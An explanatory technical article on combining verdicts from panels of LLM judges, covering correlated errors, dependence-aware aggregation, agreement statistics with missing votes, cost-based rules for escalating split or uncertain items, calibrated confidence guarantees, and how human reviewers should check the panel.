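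Choosing judges from different developers did very little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The two pairs of judges from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

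People did better by the same measure. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on an item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17.

With a correlation of 0.391, three judges provide 1.68 effective votes and two provide 1.44, so a panel of three that loses a judge loses only about a quarter of an independent vote. The missing vote can still change the panel's verdict, as in the earlier examples of deadlock.

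### Can better weighting recover the loss?

The weights in the last section came from error rates measured against human labels. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates error rates without human labels. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. Both methods assume that judges err independently given the true label.

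That assumption is a problem when judges share mistakes, because the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. In Kohli's test, the method scored 1.3 points below the plain majority on MNLI and 0.8 points above it on AlphaNLI, with almost no difference on the other two datasets. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which does require human labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but fell below the plain majority on AlphaNLI.

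Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation seems too strong, given the paper's own figures. Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The evidence shows that three particular methods did poorly, and that an evaluator who could identify the best judge could have used its extra accuracy.

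Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by modelling the dependence directly. For example, suppose two judges that always give the same verdict pass an answer, and a third, independent judge fails it. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common. Treating the three votes as independent gives odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is good. But the two matching votes carry only as much information as one, so the real odds are even.

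Their model handles less extreme cases by adding a term for every pair of judges:

log-odds that the answer is good = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes pass and 0 if it votes fail. The weight aⱼ applies to judge j alone, and bⱼₖ applies only when judges j and k both vote pass. If those two tend to pass the same bad answers, bⱼₖ is negative and their joint approval counts for less than their individual weights added together. A simpler version of the model assumes that the dependence between judges is the same for good and bad answers. The pair terms then cancel, leaving an ordinary weighted vote with corrected weights.

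The researchers fitted both versions without human labels and tested them with six judges:

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Simpler model | Model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than any Kohli found, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and Kohli didn't test this kind of model. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their models mainly with majority votes, so it's unclear whether the models would beat the best single judge.

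The full model needs a lot of data. With six judges it has 43 unknowns, and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items. With nine judges it would have 91. The model also requires a pass or fail vote from every judge. An evaluator with missing votes would have to average over both possible values of each one, which works only if the fact that a vote is missing carries no information.

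*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), a post for Amazon Science, recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This makes sense if the correlation comes from shared mistakes. But two excellent judges also have highly correlated outputs, because both are usually right, and discounting them for that would underweight good votes. The quantity to check is the correlation between the judges' errors, and measuring it requires either human labels or a model that estimates the true verdicts.

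### Which single judge the panel has to beat

Kohli found that a panel did no better than its best member, while Verga and colleagues found that a panel beat a single judge. Kohli explains the difference by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their main comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel. Their paper also gives each panel member's scores, so the panel can be compared with its best member, its average member and GPT-4. The figures below are agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

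| Dataset | Panel of three | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) |

The panel clearly beats GPT-4 and beats its average member by 0.02 to 0.03, but is roughly level with its best member. Kohli's panel shows the same pattern on MNLI, where its nine judges averaged 67.5%, the panel scored 72.0%, and the best judge scored 71.8%. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their conclusions.

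An evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI. For an evaluator with no labels, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a weak judge. With a few hundred labelled items, it makes sense to test each judge alone before paying for all of them. That many items would usually be enough to detect a gap like the 6.5 points on SNLI, but not the 0.2 points on MNLI.

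### Four reasons for a split

A split vote can come from random variation within a judge, differences in judges' standards, a hard item, or a criterion that reasonable people read differently. The votes on a single item look the same whatever the cause, but three further checks help to tell the causes apart.

| Source of the split | Same judge, run again | Pass rates across many items | Human labels |
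|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The verdict changes | Similar | People mostly agree |
| Different strictness | The verdict usually holds | Far apart | People mostly agree, and their pass rate shows which judge is closer |
| Hard item | The verdict may hold or change | Often similar | Experts agree once they have checked carefully |
| Several reasonable readings | The verdict may hold or change | Similar or far apart | Careful people stay divided |

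The causes can overlap. For example, a judge is more likely to give inconsistent verdicts on a hard item, and a vague criterion allows judges to differ in strictness.

#### Running the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same pair. These differences were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate per pair was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight pairs. Setting the temperature to zero cut the judges' average rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

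These figures may overstate random variation, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge that consistently prefers whichever answer comes first would then appear to change its verdict about half the time. One pair did reach 50% at temperature zero. Repeating exactly the same prompt would isolate the randomness.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges ten times on each item at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the share of verdicts that flipped was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, about 40% of its verdicts flipped, so an evaluator can learn little about those items from a single run.

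Repetition removes some of this noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the less stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. But a judge's majority can be wrong, and repeated runs share any blind spots the judge has.

Repeating the runs also does not settle disagreements between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that Gemini picked the same top group of models in all ten runs, yet Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges placed 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Some candidate answers had hit a length limit, which affects those percentages. If one judge passes an item in all five runs and another fails it in all five, random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

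#### Comparing pass rates

A difference in strictness between two judges shows up over many items. Let D be the share of items on which they disagree and G the gap between their pass rates. The more lenient judge alone passes (D + G)/2 of all items, and the stricter judge alone passes (D − G)/2.

As the earlier figures for Microsoft's panel showed, Claude passed the claim in nearly all its disagreements with Gemini. The other pairs were similarly one-sided. Claude passed a claim that GPT failed on 10.5% of claims, and the reverse happened on only 0.6%. GPT passed a claim that Gemini failed on about 13%, and the reverse happened on about 1%. If the judges applied the same standard and erred at random, the two directions would be about equally common. Instead, nearly every split came from one judge being more lenient than the other.

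Another judge would settle such splits according to its own strictness. It is better to state in the instructions what a claim needs to pass, and to compare each judge's pass rate with that of human raters on the same sample. Similar pass rates don't guarantee agreement, though, because two judges can each pass 60% of items without passing the same ones.

#### Asking people

Distinguishing a hard item from an ambiguous criterion requires human labels. If experts who check a long proof agree on the verdict, the proof was hard to judge but the criterion was clear. If experts understand an answer equally well but disagree about whether it is "concise", the criterion allows more than one reading, and a forced pass or fail would hide that.

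Disagreement among the judges is a poor substitute for this check. On MNLI, Kohli found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between disagreement in the panel and disagreement among people. The models often split on items that people found clear and agreed on items that people disputed.

Unanimity among three human raters is weak evidence that an item is clear. If people in general divide evenly on an item, three raters will still be unanimous 25% of the time. If 80% of people favour one verdict, three raters will be unanimous 52% of the time. With ten raters, an evenly divided item would look unanimous only 0.2% of the time.

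Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of human ratings between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulation to real ratings of qualities such as toxicity and offensiveness. They then generated one model whose answers followed the human distribution and another whose answers departed from it, and tested which designs could reliably tell the two apart. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough under at least one way of scoring the models. The designs that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item.

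The best division between items and raters depends on what the benchmark measures. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more items to match the majority label and more raters to capture the range of opinion. "More than ten" is therefore not a minimum for every evaluation. The required budget may also be larger than the first study suggests, because its simulation drew each rating separately. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the behaviour of individual raters and finds that significant results then require more ratings.

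### Measuring agreement when votes are missing

Evaluators often report a single figure for how well their judges agree, and missing votes can inflate it. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match. It can be high by chance alone. For example, two judges who each pass 90% of items at random will agree 82% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, as Cohen's kappa does for two raters:

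κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed percent agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each verdict is overall. The score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The usual version of the score needs the same number of votes on every item. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) therefore calls it unsuitable when raters label only part of the data, and one common workaround is to keep only the items that everybody rated.

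Krippendorff's alpha can use incomplete items. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

For pass/fail votes, Dₒ is the share of other votes on the same item that differ from a given vote, averaged over all votes. Dₑ is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the whole pool differ. An item with two votes out of three still contributes, but an item with only one vote drops out because there is no other vote to compare.

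Suppose three judges grade 100 answers. They agree on 80, with 50 passes and 30 fails, and split two to one on the other 20, with ten majorities for pass and ten for fail. Now suppose 12 of the 20 split items each lose one vote, perhaps because the hard answers are also long and a judge runs out of time. If the votes are lost at random, the two remaining judges will typically disagree on eight of those items and agree on four.

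| Calculation | Items used | Observed agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote present | 100 | 86.7% | 0.72 (kappa or alpha) |
| Complete items only | 88 | 93.9% | 0.87 (kappa) |
| All available pairs | 100 | 88.9% | 0.77 (alpha) |

Kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.87 because the calculation dropped 12 of the items on which the judges disagreed, even though their judgments were the same. Alpha stays closer to the original figure but is still slightly too high because an item with two votes has less weight than an item with three.

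The same thing happens in the 100-item example from the last section, where the missing votes also fell mostly on contested items. Kappa on the 84 complete items is 0.55, while alpha on all 100 is 0.49. When no votes are missing, the choice of statistic hardly matters. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found little difference between the two estimates across 81 simulated scenarios.

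Alpha can't correct for a judge whose votes are missing on exactly the items where it would have dissented. If all 12 lost votes in the table had been dissents, the remaining pairs would agree on every affected item, and alpha would be 0.88. Versions of kappa adapted for missing ratings have the same weakness. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) shows how to calculate a Fleiss-type kappa when some ratings are missing, but notes that the formula assumes they are missing completely at random.

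Agreement estimates from small samples can also be imprecise. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reanalyzes a well-known example with twelve items, four raters and some missing scores. Alpha is 0.743, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.459 to 1.000, which is from moderate to perfect agreement.

Even a precise agreement figure doesn't measure accuracy. Kohli's nine judges had almost the same alpha on all three language datasets, between 0.546 and 0.577, while the panel's accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 88.7%.

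Evaluators need to decide separately how to count deliberate abstentions. One option in *Sparse Probability of Agreement* is to treat a missing label as its own category, so that two judges who both abstain count as agreeing. That is reasonable if both judges found the evidence insufficient, but two timeouts during the same outage would also count as agreement. In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, human raters could call a case "unassessable", and the researchers calculated agreement both with and without those cases. Evaluators of AI judges can do the same if their logs separate abstentions from failures.

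## Withholding the panel verdict and escalating the item

When a panel splits two to one, an evaluator can withhold the verdict instead of accepting the majority's answer. The evaluator can then escalate the item to a stronger model, a search for evidence or a person.

The log needs a separate field for whether the panel reached a verdict, because this can't be inferred from whether any judge abstained. If one of three judges abstains and the other two vote pass, a majority rule still passes the answer. If all three vote and split two to one, the panel may still withhold its verdict because the evaluator decided beforehand that such a vote is too weak to act on.

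### When a review is worth its cost

The classic rule for withholding a decision is Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow set out in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Under this rule, a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to name a character when guessing is expected to do more harm than refusing. The same reasoning applies to a panel, even if a wrong pass and a wrong fail do different amounts of harm.

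Suppose a wrong pass costs 10, a wrong fail costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. Let p be the probability, given the votes, that the answer deserves to pass. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

pass: 10(1 − p)

fail: p

review: 0.5.

Passing the answer has an expected loss no higher than that of a review if 10(1 − p) ≤ 0.5, so p must be at least 0.95. Failing it has an expected loss no higher than that of a review if p is at most 0.5. Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.5 and 0.95.

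Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, A the cost of a wrong pass, B the cost of a wrong fail and R the cost of a review. The evaluator should pass the answer if p ≥ 1 − R/A, fail it if p ≤ R/B, and review it in between. Once R reaches AB/(A + B), no value of p justifies a review. With A = 10 and B = 1, that limit is 0.91, so if a review needs a specialist and costs 1, the evaluator should always force a verdict, passing the answer if p is at least 10/11 and failing it otherwise. If both kinds of error cost 1, as they might on a routine benchmark, the better verdict has an expected cost of at most 0.5, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

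The value of p comes from the votes. The table uses the same assumptions as before: the three judges are independent, each is right 80% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common.

| Votes | Chance the answer is good | Review costs 0.5 | Review costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 98.5% | Pass | Pass |
| PP- | 94.1% | Review | Pass |
| PPF | 80% | Review | Fail |
| PF- | 50% | Fail (a review costs the same) | Fail |
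| PFF, FF- or FFF | 20% or less | Fail | Fail |

The item with a two-to-one majority for passing needs review and the deadlocked item doesn't, because passing a bad answer does much more harm here than failing a good one. Of the 100 items used earlier to compare counting rules, the panel would pass 50, fail 30 and send 20 to reviewers. The expected loss is 23.2, compared with 27.9 if the evaluator forces a verdict on every item and 50 if people review them all.

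These results depend on how accurate the probabilities are. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts on MNLI. A unanimous pass with that reliability would fall below 95%, so it would need a review.

### Coverage and error among decided items

Describing a panel that can withhold verdicts requires both its coverage (the share of items it decides) and its error rate on those items. Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

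Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. Panel A gives a verdict on every item and is right on 57 easy items and 24 hard ones, for an accuracy of 81%. Panel B is right on 54 easy items and would be right on 20 hard ones, but it withholds its verdict on every hard item. Its reported accuracy is therefore 90%, although panel A is better on both kinds of item. A fair comparison would either penalize B for the items it withholds or score both panels on the same items. On the easy items alone, A's accuracy is 95% and B's is 90%.

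The 21-judge panel that Scarinci and colleagues used on product data was right on 95.0% of products overall, 100% of the 36% with unanimous votes, and 65.1% of the 1.4% on which no label won half the votes. Deciding only the unanimous items would have raised the panel's accuracy to 100% without improving a single vote. (The 100% is also partly built in, because the researchers accepted the original label without review whenever the panel agreed with it.)

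### Escalating when a judge is unsure

Chow's rule needs a reliable probability, but a judge's own confidence is often too high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared GPT-4's confidence in its pairwise verdicts with how often people agreed with them. On one dataset the two differed by about 22 percentage points on average.

The remedy has three steps. The first is to estimate the judge's confidence by simulating several people. The judge sees a few examples of one person's past preferences and then compares the new pair of answers. It repeats this with examples from other people, typically five people in all, and the software averages the probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. This method reduced the 22-point gap to 9.5 points.

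The second step sets a confidence threshold, using about 500 pairs that people have labelled. The software starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs above it. It then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, to allow for sampling error. For example, five disagreements in 100 pairs give a limit of about 9.1%. The software lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this limit exceeds the disagreement rate the evaluator allows.

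The third step arranges judges from cheap to expensive, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral 7B judges the pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is below its threshold too, the system withholds a verdict.

The guarantee is

P(the verdict agrees with people | the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

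where α is the allowed disagreement rate. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pairs. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so up to one calibration sample in ten may produce thresholds that miss the target.

These are the results on pairs from Chatbot Arena:

| Target agreement | Average agreement achieved | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
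| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 11.9% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% | 26.3% |

When GPT-4 alone judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The upper limit in the second step was essential. *Trust or Escalate* reports that in a test on summaries with a 90% target, the full method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, while a GPT-4 judge whose threshold came from the raw disagreement rate met it in only 47.5%.

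The savings are less clear, because the paper's reported cost reduction of up to 40% relative to GPT-4 compares both systems with the same number of simulated people. With five simulated people, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage at the 85% target fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so simulating one person looks like better value.

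All three judges are now obsolete, so the coverage figures are mainly of historical interest, but the calibration procedure works with any judge. Its guarantee holds only if the labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the new ones. The guarantee applies to the average over all decided pairs, so a system that agrees with people 90% of the time overall could agree with them only 70% of the time on legal questions.

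### Calling a third judge only to break a split

A simpler design needs no confidence scores. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses two judges and adds a third only if they disagree. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes the method under an earlier name. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B each compared an answer with a reference and marked the answer true or false, and GPT-3.5 decided the verdict when they disagreed.

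Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of all three. If the first two agree, they already have a majority, and the third can't change the outcome. If they disagree, the third judge votes and the panel is complete. This also holds with more than two labels, though three different verdicts then produce a deadlock, as they would in the full panel. Larger panels can also stop once a majority agrees, such as three judges in a panel of five.

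Skipping the third judge when the first two agree doesn't give the same result under every rule. If any single judge can veto, the third could still block an answer that the first two passed, and if scores are averaged, its score would still affect the result. The third judge must work from the same prompt without seeing the earlier verdicts, since it might otherwise vote differently. If one of the first two verdicts is missing, the software has to call the third judge, because one vote isn't a majority of three.

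Badshah and Sajjad report that their method reduces use of the third judge by 82% to 94%. Across 7,500 answers, they called it 1,318 times, or for 17.6% of them. The first two judges still assessed every answer, so total calls fell from 22,500 to 16,318, a saving of 27%. The panel makes 2 + d calls per item instead of three, where d is the rate at which the first two judges disagree, so it can never save more than a third of its calls. The financial saving can be larger if the third judge is by far the most expensive. Savings shrink on difficult material because the first two judges disagree more often, on as many as 44.3% of answers to questions about recent events.

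When the third judge doesn't vote, the evaluator also can't tell a unanimous verdict from a two-to-one verdict, or measure how often all three judges make the same mistake. Running the full panel on a random sample of items would let the evaluator estimate how often each happens, with few extra judge calls.

### Checking verdicts on which the judges agree

A panel that escalates only split votes can't catch an error that every judge makes. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes sending an item to a person whenever the judges' scores vary by more than a set amount, which has the same weakness. Dussert has built the software but hasn't yet tested this rule.

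*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tests a panel for shared errors before using it. The panel consists of three small models that judge whether factual claims are true without looking anything up. The evaluator first gives the panel a set of claims known to be false and measures the correlation between the judges' mistakes. The evaluator also divides the rate at which all three accept the same false claim by the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. If the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, the evaluator treats the panel as high-risk.

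From then on, every claim that a high-risk panel accepts by majority goes back to the same three judges, who vote again with a trusted reference, and this second vote decides the verdict. Claims the panel rejected stay rejected, so the extra check can remove false accepts but can't add any. If the panel isn't high-risk, its original verdicts stand.

One test used claims in which the researchers had altered a number, such as a date. The correlation was 0.40, and all three judges accepted the same false claim about three times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Zhou and Lin then compared several policies on new samples of 150 true and 150 false claims. The last column applies the costs from the start of this section, with 0.5 for each reference.

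| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | References needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 | 703 |
| Check only splits | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 | 407 |
| Check every majority accept (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 151 | 139 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 300 | 150 |

Checking splits used nearly as many references as JuryProbe but still let through a fifth of the false claims, all of them accepted unanimously. JuryProbe let none through, but it wrongly rejected 42% of the true claims because nobody checked the rejections. Checking everything avoided both errors and costs only slightly more here. With these results, JuryProbe is cheaper than checking everything only if a reference costs more than 0.42 times as much as a wrong fail. (Zhou and Lin write "below", but their figures imply the reverse.)

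The perfect record also depended on excellent references. For scientific claims, Zhou and Lin replaced these references with passages from a basic keyword search. False accepts still fell, from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%, probably because the search often missed the relevant passage.

The risk test contributes less than the evidence check. Whenever the test flags a panel, JuryProbe does exactly what a simple rule to check every accept would do. The test saves references only when it finds that checking is unnecessary, as it did on a specially constructed set of self-contradictory claims, where it saved about 85 references per 300 claims. The panel accepted 1.3% of the false claims, and checking its accepts would have lowered this rate only to 0.9%. Checking every claim would have raised the rate to 13.8%, because judges given a reference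 often overlooked the contradiction inside the claim.

On natural claims, Zhou and Lin found no panel that the test could reliably clear. The test flagged the panel in every sample of one scientific dataset and in eight of ten samples of a commonsense dataset. A team that already has good references could therefore skip the test and check every accept verdict.

### Newer guarantees, and what happens when the items change

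Several papers from 2026 extend the approach of Jung and colleagues, often with conformal methods. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that limits the error rate on new items, without assuming a particular distribution for the judge's scores. *SCOPE* (2026) applies them to pairwise comparisons and estimates uncertainty from the judge's preferences in both answer orders. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), an uncertain judge returns both answers as possible winners and can pass the pair to a person.

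*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calibrates two uncertainty thresholds for a judge that checks whether answers are correct and can search the web. The judge's first verdict stands if its uncertainty is no higher than the first threshold. Otherwise, the judge reads the top three search results and gives a new verdict, to which the second threshold applies. When Qwen3-8B judged answers to Natural Questions with a maximum error rate of 20%, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82%.

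Stricter limits left much less for the same judge to decide, even with the search:

| Maximum error rate | Coverage on TriviaQA | Coverage on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |

The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the software searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The paper includes a stricter version that corrects for this search. In the main experiments, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every configuration, but an average can meet the limit even if many individual samples exceed it.

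A limit on total errors also counts a wrong pass and a wrong fail equally, so an evaluator who considers a wrong pass ten times as bad should calibrate separate thresholds for passes and fails. The limit covers only errors measured against the calibration labels, which in the main experiments came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as certificates of correctness.

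All these guarantees can fail if the new items differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 3% of the easy items it decides and 20% of the hard ones. If 90% of its decided items are easy, its error rate is 4.7%. If only half are easy on a new benchmark, the rate rises to 11.5%, although the judge and the threshold are the same.

Some changes did more damage than others in experiments. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from another. At the 90% target, coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%, but 90.7% of runs still met the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches after three months, when many of the top results had changed, and the error rates stayed within their limits. This tested only a change in the evidence, because the questions and answers stayed the same.

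In a harsher test, Zhou and Lin began with a panel that their risk test had cleared on self-contradictory claims, then gradually replaced the false claims with other kinds. Once all the false claims had altered numbers, the unchecked panel accepted 42.9% of them. When only 10% of the false claims had been replaced, repeating the risk test with new labels flagged nine out of ten samples if the new claims had altered numbers, but only three out of ten if they had altered names.

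Evaluators need to keep labelling a few new items, especially after changing the judge, the prompt or the models under test. If a person checks 59 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The sample must come from verdicts that the panel would otherwise have accepted, because checking only escalated items doesn't measure the error rate among accepted ones.

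### What human reviewers should see

Scarinci and colleagues focused human review on cases where the panel disagreed with the original label. An expert settled all 1,416 of these cases, which made up 11.1% of the dataset. The published totals imply that the panel was right on 786, the original label was right on 470, and neither was right on 160. Automatically accepting the panel's verdict would have left errors in 44% of these cases.

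Reviewers need the same material as the judges (the question, the answer, the grading instructions and any reference) and permission to look for more evidence. They shouldn't know which model wrote the answer. Badshah and Sajjad hid the source of each answer from their human annotators and allowed them to search the web.

Deciding whether reviewers should see the judges' verdicts is harder. A judge's reasoning may help a reviewer notice a flaw they would otherwise miss, but it may also lead them to repeat the judge's mistake. A sensible compromise is to have reviewers record a verdict before seeing the judges' reasons, then let them revise it, and to log both verdicts. Including some items on which the panel agreed also helps, so that reviewers don't assume every item is difficult. Those items can also serve as the random check on accepted verdicts.

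Scarinci and colleagues' audit of 400 labels offers limited evidence on whether seeing the panel's verdict sways a reviewer. The first reviewer saw the panel's majority label and the second didn't, yet they chose the same label on 395 items. Seeing the panel's label apparently made little difference, but the panel had agreed with the original label on all of these items. A reviewer might be easier to sway when the panel's vote is split.

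Reviewers, like judges, should be able to abstain and should give a reason when they do. In the same audit, the first reviewer overturned 12 of 400 labels and was unsure about six. Scarinci and colleagues report an error rate of 3.0% if the unsure cases are counted as correct or excluded, and 4.5% if they are counted as errors. The choice hardly matters with so few unsure cases, but it could matter a great deal among items that reached reviewers because they were difficult.

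Chow's rule also favours review less often when reviewers can be wrong. Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels, and on average 90.2% of people chose the majority's answer on pairs that the system decided, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it withheld a verdict. A single reviewer would differ from the majority on almost one in five of the withheld pairs. If reviewers were wrong that often in the opening example, a review would be the cheapest option only when p was between about 0.88 and 0.92, instead of between 0.5 and 0.95. Three reviewers would make fewer mistakes, but at 0.5 each they would cost more than a review could save in that example. When people disagree this much, clarifying the instructions is likely to help more than adding reviewers.

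### When there isn't time to review everything

If escalated items outnumber the available reviews, the best order depends on what the evaluation is for. A team that must accept or reject each answer should first review the items where a review saves the most. The saving is the cost of the better forced verdict minus the cost of the review. With the original costs and reliable reviewers, a review saves 0.30 on a PPF item and 0.09 on a PP- item. In the 100-item example, a team with time for only 14 reviews should use them all on the 14 PPF items and pass the six PP- items without review. With time for only ten, it should fail the four unreviewed PPF items, because their 80% chance of being good is below the 91% needed for a forced pass.

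A researcher who wants an accurate pass rate should choose withheld items for review at random. Suppose a panel passes 600 of 1,000 answers, fails 200 and withholds its verdict on 200, and reviewers have time for 80. If they review a random 80 and pass 52, about 65% of all the withheld answers probably deserve to pass. The overall pass rate is then about 73%, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. If they review the shortest or oldest items first and pass 52, the remaining 120 may be quite different, so the researcher can safely report only that the pass rate is between 65.2% and 77.2%.

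An item that a reviewer examined but couldn't settle needs a different status from one that nobody reached. More reviewing time would resolve many of the unreached items, but one that a careful reviewer couldn't settle may need better evidence or a clearer criterion. Until an item is settled, a release process can apply its stated default, and a benchmark should keep the item in the denominator and report it as unresolved.
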